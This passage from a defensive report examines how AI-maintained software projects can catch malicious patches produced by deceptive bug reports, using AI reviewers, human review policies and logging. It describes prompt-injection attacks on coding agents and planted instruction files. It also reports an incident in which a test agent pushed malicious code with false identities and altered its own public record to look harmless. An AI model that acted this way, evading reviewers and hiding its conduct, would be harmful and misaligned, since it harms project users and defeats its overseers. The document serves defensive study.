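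Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of the successful attack patches, depending on the model that wrote them, while Bandit flagged 10% to 13%. Semgrep did best on planted commands and unsafe loading, where the code calls recognizably dangerous functions. It flagged almost none of the roughly 300 honest repairs. An unattended project could therefore block every patch that raises a Semgrep warning and lose few honest repairs, though most attacks would still get through.

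Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all three kinds of evidence had the best single result, reaching 75.8% accuracy and catching about 70% of the attacks. The same setup was 98.1% accurate on SWExploit's older, partly reconstructed reports. A high score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a setup will detect new ones.

### AI reviewers on malicious pull requests

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own AI reviewer, PRGuard, on malicious pull requests, regardless of who had written them. PRGuard proposes a specific vulnerability, then checks it against the surrounding code. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 43 of 63 malicious pull requests (68%) and 5 of 50 harmless ones (10%). With DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 of the malicious ones (78%) and 4 of the harmless ones (8%). In 37 of the 63 malicious pull requests, the change visibly removed a protection.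 In seven others, a security fix left out a check it needed, and PRGuard blocked only four of those seven with each model.

An AI reviewer can also block a malicious patch for the wrong reason. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 malicious pull requests but identified the real flaw in only 16. A person given the wrong diagnosis might still look further, but an unattended agent would probably fix the reported problem and resubmit the patch with the real flaw still in it. GitHub's scanner CodeQL had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases but found none of the flaws.

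An AI reviewer's detection rate also depends on the software around the model. For *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks that pass the target project's tests. When a whole attack was in one pull request, detection ranged from 42% for OpenCodeReview with DeepSeek V4 Flash to 79% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all three review tools used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, detection ranged from 56% to 67%.

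How much a reviewer reads at once matters more. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the three tools detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed each pull request separately, even with 24 harmless ones in between, and 16% to 22% when they reviewed everything together. The reviewer on an unattended project should therefore examine one pull request at a time, but should still be able to look up the project's history, because hiding it lowered detection by another 4 to 11 percentage points.

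Some kinds of flaw remain hard even for strong models to catch. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI reviewers about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known vulnerabilities under misleading descriptions. The reviewers' instructions did not mention security. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected more than 80% of the changes that let attackers inject database commands or code, and did so for the right reason. For use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, the rates fell to 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for GPT-5.5. The researchers had excluded every pull request that two cheaper models both rejected, so the remaining ones were harder than average.

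Shen and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies, but on honest mistakes rather than attacks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 the same 90 Django patches to review. All of the patches passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, even at high effort, a setting that makes the model work longer before it answers. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. It rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting.

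These figures don't apply directly to security. The prompt told the models not to reject a patch over security remarks alone, and in 32 of the 55 cases the issue may not have required the behavior that the stricter tests checked. Two of the three authors also work for a company whose product uses AI review as a merge gate, though the results are unfavorable to such gates.

### A thousand issues, ten of them malicious

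The effect of these rates on a project depends on how rare attacks are. The table assumes that 1,000 issues arrive, 10 of them malicious, and that the AI maintainer writes one patch for each. It also assumes that every patch passes the tests and that all 10 malicious issues produce harmful patches. A 1% share of attacks is probably high for most projects. The first two rows use the detection and false-alarm rates measured for PRGuard, and the third uses the estimates from SWEADV.

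| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRGuard with GPT-5.5 | 68% | 10% | 6.8 | 3.2 | 99 | 6% |
| PRGuard with DeepSeek v4-pro | 78% | 8% | 7.8 | 2.2 | 79 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with issue, patch and scanner findings | 70% | 3% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 30 | 19% |

In the second row, the reviewer blocks 87 patches, of which about eight are attacks. An owner who automatically rejects all 87 loses 79 honest fixes, and two harmful patches still reach users. If one of the 1,000 issues were malicious, the reviewer would still block about 80 honest fixes, and about one in a hundred blocked patches would be an attack.

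The false-alarm figures are less certain. Four false alarms in 50 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 19% (95% Wilson interval), or 30 to 190 false alarms per 1,000 harmless pull requests. The harmless pull requests were also security fixes, and a reviewer might raise fewer objections to ordinary patches.

If only half of the malicious issues led to a harmful patch that passed the tests, as in SWEADV, the second reviewer would miss about one attack instead of two. But if each of ten harmful patches had an independent 22% chance of getting past the reviewer, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did.

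### When a second reviewer adds protection

An owner might add a second reviewer and block any patch that either one flags. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same attacks:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Two reviewers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an attack when the first has missed it. If the two versions of PRGuard were independent, they would both miss about 7% of attacks (0.22 × 0.32), or 0.7 of the ten. If their false alarms were also independent, the total would rise to about 170. At the other extreme, if the GPT-5.5 version missed every attack that the DeepSeek version missed, the pair would miss 2.2 of the ten.

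An AI reviewer may miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the patch. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share training data and blind spots, so a pair of them misses nearly as much as either one alone. A deceptive bug report makes this worse, because the attacker has chosen a request that the coding agent accepts as reasonable, and a reviewer running on the same model may well accept it too.

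Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured part of this effect using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and documentation that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Starting a fresh session made little difference on its own.

The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, did no better alone than the model that wrote the material. Song also could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. The experiment supports choosing a strong reviewer from another developer, but because the errors were not attacks, it can't show how many more attacks such a reviewer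 would stop.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that a model scores the same patch higher when it is presented as the model's own work than as another model's, so the reviewer should not be shown who wrote it. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 improved its drafts by reviewing them, but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, perhaps because it had already caught most of the errors it could find. Neither paper tested deliberately planted vulnerabilities.

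Repository owners may not know whether their coding agent and AI reviewer run on different models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely show which model a product uses. Two products with different names could use the same one.

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help much if the attacker's text reaches both models. Suppose the fixing agent writes a summary explaining why the login limit had to be removed. A reviewer that reads this summary first starts from the attacker's argument, restated by the agent. The reviewer should receive the patch and the repository but not the agent's conversation or summary. Shen and colleagues set up their reviewers this way, each in a closed container with no saved settings and no messages from the agent that wrote the patch.

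It is less clear whether the reviewer should see the issue. The issue contains the attacker's story, but without it the reviewer can't tell which parts of the patch nobody requested. In SWEADV, judges did better with the issue and the patch than with the patch alone. In one attack, though, the patch combined a requested option to skip checks with code that recorded fingerprints of the machine's secrets, and the judge accepted all of it as the requested feature. A project could use two reviews, one that compares the patch with the issue and one that checks the code against the owner's security rules without the issue. Nobody has yet measured how well that works against deceptive bug reports.

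The coding agent and the AI reviewer may also load the same instruction files. If a stranger writes a CLAUDE.md that tells agents to ignore a flaw, as in the attack on Claude's code review, a second model that reads the file gets the same instruction. The owner should keep the reviewer's instructions where neither the agent nor a pull request can change them.

Even a reviewer that shares none of these weaknesses may not know what the owner wants. Wang and colleagues describe a PRWeaver attack in which changes to a "trust this browser" feature let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user reset their password. The reviewer described the changes correctly but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, and raised no security concern. Another model could easily have reached the same conclusion. If the owner had written down that a password reset must end every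 trusted session, either model could have checked the patch against that rule, and a protected test of that rule could have blocked the merge without using a model.

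## What human review catches and where to require it

An owner can require human approval before the agent runs, before a merge or before a release, and the reviewer sees something different at each point.

### Approving the run, the merge and the release

| Approval | What the person sees | What a careful person can stop | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | The issue or pull request, before the agent starts | A clearly hostile request, and everything that would follow from it | Hidden text, a plausible deceptive bug report, malicious code in a dependency |
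| Merge | The patch, its description and the results of automated checks | A vulnerability in the patch, or code that nobody requested | Credential theft during the run, altered files in a shared cache, flaws that the person overlooks |
| Release | The list of merged changes and, if the project builds it first, the finished package | A harmful change that someone noticed after the merge, or a package that doesn't match the source code | A flaw among many merged changes, or a release that someone uploads directly with a stolen token |

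The person who approves a run decides before there is any code to read. Isbarov and colleagues point out that requiring approval removes the exposure only while approval is withheld, so they treat it as a different way of running the service, not as a defense, and give it no success rate. An honest customer could have written the complaint about locked accounts, so someone who reads it has no good reason to refuse the run.

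Of the three, only approval before a merge shows a person the patch itself, but it comes too late to protect the runner's credentials.

Requiring approval for a release works only if nobody can publish without it. Anyone with Cline's npm token could publish without approval. The approver can't reread every change in a busy week, so their time is better spent reviewing the output of a program that compares the finished package with the source code and lists new dependencies.

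### How often people read agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and a person had reviewed about 16%.

The gap between agents and people is much smaller within the same projects. In projects where the data included pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But 26% of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an AI agent, such as instructions to fix something, compared with under 2% on human-written work. The remaining comments include remarks as short as "thanks", so they don't show that someone examined the code either.

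A developer may read an agent's code before opening the pull request, so a missing review record doesn't prove that nobody looked. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

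Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review became more common. In mid-2025, over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that in projects with at least 500 stars, 1,249 of 11,048 closed pull requests by agents (11%) had no human comment. That sample includes rejected pull requests, and a comment is not necessarily a review.

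These estimates differ so much because the studies sampled different projects and periods and counted different things. An AI maintainer that acts on a stranger's issue is also an unusual case, since there may be no developer who started the agent and looked at its work.

### One company's reviewers under growing load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year of June 2025. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

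To estimate how AI tools affected output, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using the tools. They then subtracted changes that affected everyone:

estimated effect = change among developers who started using AI − change in the same months among colleagues whose use of AI did not change

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences design, or a staggered one when people start at different times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew further with continued use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025.

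The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The review figures below are company-wide trends, so unlike the output estimate, they have no comparison group.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the change | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
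| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers coped with the load by examining each change less closely, although some may have read a change carefully and had nothing to say.

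The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they say these measures miss defects and long-term costs. The measures are even less informative about planted vulnerabilities, because people reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a well-hidden vulnerability causes no trouble for honest users. The developers were also company employees, not strangers with a reason to deceive the reviewer.

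Some evidence suggests that people examine AI-written code more closely than other code. At the same company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. This extra attention to each change may not be enough when the number of changes triples.

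### Routine approval

Reviewers may also become less careful after seeing many harmless changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

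Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later study of the same dataset, found no clear trend for human-written pull requests but again found rising approval for agents' pull requests. The agents' changes stayed about the same size.

Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, in which case more approvals would be reasonable. They favor habituation as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But a reviewer who had good reason to trust an agent might also comment less.

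Either explanation could help an attacker. A reviewer may have concluded from 100 good patches that the agent is reliable, but all 100 came from honest requests, so they are weak evidence of what the agent will write when someone is trying to deceive it.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast this result with their own finding that humans now review more of the changes agents make. Both can be true, because a project can review more changes while examining each one less thoroughly.

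### Whether people notice the flaw

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and most reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests. They said they paid more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI. With an AI maintainer, that person may be a stranger whose expertise nobody knows. The survey relied on self-reports, which may differ from what reviewers actually do.

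*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 people as they coded with an AI assistant. Only two caught security problems that their task had not mentioned. One saw that a page for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The second asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

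These participants were writing code rather than reviewing it before a merge, and nobody had planted the flaws. A reviewer told to look for vulnerabilities might do better, but an attacker would also make a flaw harder to spot than an accidental one. None of these studies measures how often maintainers catch deliberately planted flaws, so there is no human detection rate to compare with those of AI reviewers. The two security experts who judged the patches from deceptive bug reports don't provide one either, because they were checking whether each patch had achieved a known goal.

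Przymus and colleagues say that manual review helps only if reviewers get involved early, have enough expertise and make the effort to investigate. They expect fatigue and limited context to let plausible attacks through. In the Django revert, for example, a reviewer who didn't know why the check existed might have believed the complaint.

Reviewers can also miss invisible characters or an altered address in a long lock file, even when they read carefully. A program should check for both before a person starts reading.

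### A maintainer who refused malicious code

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a maintainer had stopped a real attempt by an AI agent to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a test of its hacking ability. AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the developer's misuse filters. The agent proposed the change and used false identities to press for its approval, but the maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it.

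Separately, a member of the public suspected that some code from the agent was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance" rather than on a reliable technical barrier.

The case shows that a person can stop malicious code even under social pressure. It is also better evidence than a success story a maintainer chose to tell, because AISI found the activity through its own security monitoring and then searched all 122 test runs for similar behavior.

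This one case still can't show how often maintainers catch such attempts. If it counts as one attempt and no misses, the formula used earlier for failed attacks gives an upper limit of 1.96² ÷ (1 + 1.96²), or 79%, for the true miss rate, so the result is compatible with maintainers missing three out of four such attempts.

The maintainer was also judging a proposal from unfamiliar accounts. A harmful patch from the project's own AI maintainer would come from an agent whose work the reviewer may approve every day. If that agent can merge changes without review, no one can reject the patch before it is merged.

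### Reading 30 changes out of 200

An owner who can't have people read everything could require review only for sensitive files, such as login code and workflow definitions. The following example assumes that:

- the agent proposes 200 changes a week;
- reading one change properly takes 15 minutes;
- 30 of the changes touch sensitive files;
- a person who reads a harmful change recognizes it 70% of the time.

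In this illustrative example, reading all 200 changes takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job, while reading only the 30 sensitive ones takes 7.5 hours.

Suppose a deceptive bug report gets the agent to change the configuration library by adding the helper from the earlier example, which runs commands after a secret phrase. The agent puts the helper in the ordinary source file where a real crash occurred. The patch passes the tests, and nobody reads it because the file isn't on the sensitive list. On a public project, the attacker may be able to read the list before choosing a file.

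The owner could also have a person read a random sample of the other 170 changes, or read any that an AI reviewer flags. The last row of the table uses PRGuard's better result, with 78% detection and 8% false alarms.

| What people read | Changes per week | Hours per week | Chance of stopping the harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 50 | 70% |
| Sensitive files only | 30 | 7.5 | 0% |
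| Sensitive files and 20 random others | 50 | 12.5 | 8% |
| Sensitive files and others flagged by an AI reviewer | about 44 | about 11 | 55% |

The 70% figure would probably not hold over a 50-hour reading load, so reading everything may have less of an advantage than it appears to. The random sample is a poor way to catch a single attack. It is more useful for showing what kinds of problems the other rules miss, and an attacker can't plan around it.

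In the last row, the attack is stopped only if the harmful change is flagged and the reviewer then recognizes it, which happens 55% of the time (0.78 × 0.70). Automatically blocking every flagged change would stop the attack 78% of the time, but would also block about 14 legitimate fixes a week. A reviewer recovers those fixes but sometimes approves an attack. An owner could make that mistake less common by rejecting flagged changes by default and approving one only when the reviewer can explain why the warning is wrong.

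The person might also do better than 70% on flagged changes because the warning shows them where to look. But the warning could mislead them, since an AI reviewer can block a malicious patch for the wrong reason, as CodeRabbit sometimes did.

### Choosing what people must read

File paths are only one way to select changes for review.

| A person must read a change if | Example of what this catches | Example of what this misses |
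|---|---|---|
| It touches a listed file | Weaker password checks in the login code | The helper in the configuration library |
| A stranger requested it | The complaint about locked accounts | A maintainer's request that repeats a stranger's text |
| It removes a security check | The Django revert | New code that adds a vulnerability |
| It adds or changes a dependency | An altered download address in the lock file | Malicious code in a version the project already uses |
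| It changes a workflow or instruction file | A merged CLAUDE.md that tells every later run to ignore a flaw | The same instruction in an issue |

The requester rule would have caught the helper in the configuration library, since it came from a stranger's bug report. But an AI maintainer on a public project may get most of its work from strangers, so the rule could send nearly all 200 changes to a person. The rule makes more sense combined with another. For example, a stranger's request to change how the program handles passwords might need two readers instead of one.

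The rule about removed security checks depends on what the patch does, regardless of where the file is. A program that recognized every visibly removed protection would have sent 59% of the malicious pull requests in the PRGuard test to a person. Some cases are easy to recognize, such as a patch that deletes lines from a recorded security fix or edits a security test. Others need judgment. For example, a program may not recognize a line that counts wrong passwords as a security check, so the owner would have to label that line or rely on an AI reviewer.

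The rules for dependencies, workflows and instruction files are easier to enforce because a program can recognize these changes from the files involved, and the changes have unusually wide effects. An owner with only a few hours a week should therefore start by reviewing these, then add changes that remove security checks or touch the most sensitive code. AI flags can cover some of what remains, but a selective policy will always be weakest on ordinary files.

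A program outside the agent should apply the rules to the final patch, and the project's branch rules should block the merge until a person approves. If the agent itself determined which of its changes were sensitive, an attacker could manipulate it into classifying a malicious change as routine. The program must also cancel the approval if the patch changes afterwards.

Attackers can split a vulnerability across several harmless-looking requests, as in MOSAIC-Bench, so the reviewer also needs to see related earlier changes. This takes longer than 15 minutes. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals by the same person. Neither measure has been tested for its effect on attacks, but both take little effort.

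### Finding and undoing harm after a merge

Some harmful changes will get through review, and ordinary maintenance may not reveal them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human-written code, and those modifications were more often corrections than adaptations to new needs. If people return to the code mainly when it malfunctions, a vulnerability that breaks nothing could remain for a long time.

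Logs help the owner work out what happened once someone finds a problem. A useful log records the text the model received, the instruction files and plugins the harness loaded, every command and its result, and the change that followed. It should also link each change to the issue that prompted it. If the owner discovers that a request came from an attacker, they can then look up everything else the agent did for that account. If a dependency turns out to be malicious, they can find which runs installed it.

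Przymus and colleagues note that logging and labels for the agent's changes are often optional in automated repair systems, which makes an attack harder to investigate. The agent must not be able to edit the log. In AISI's case, the agent altered its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone questioned its pull request. Logs can also contain credentials, so the project should remove them from the logs and keep the full record private.

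Logging alone doesn't alert anyone to a problem. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test began on July 25, but AISI didn't discover it until July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. It concluded that real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner. An AI maintainer's owner could set up alerts for connections to unfamiliar sites or for releases made outside an approved workflow.

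Reversing a recent change is easy, because git can undo it with a new commit. But at 200 changes a week, a flaw found after four weeks may have been followed by 800 other changes, some of which may depend on the flawed code. A delay between merge and release gives people time to find a problem while it can still be fixed in the repository alone.

After a release, undoing the commit is only part of the work. If the commit removed the web application's login limit, restoring it would not protect accounts whose passwords the attacker had already guessed, so the owner would have to reset those passwords. If the agent leaked a token, the owner would have to revoke it and check that it no longer works, which Cline failed to do at first. Users of a library also need a corrected version and a warning, because changing the repository doesn't update their installed copies.

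The owner should pause the agent during this work and personally decide which changes to reverse. Otherwise, an attacker could open an issue, call a genuine security fix malicious, and urge the agent to undo it.
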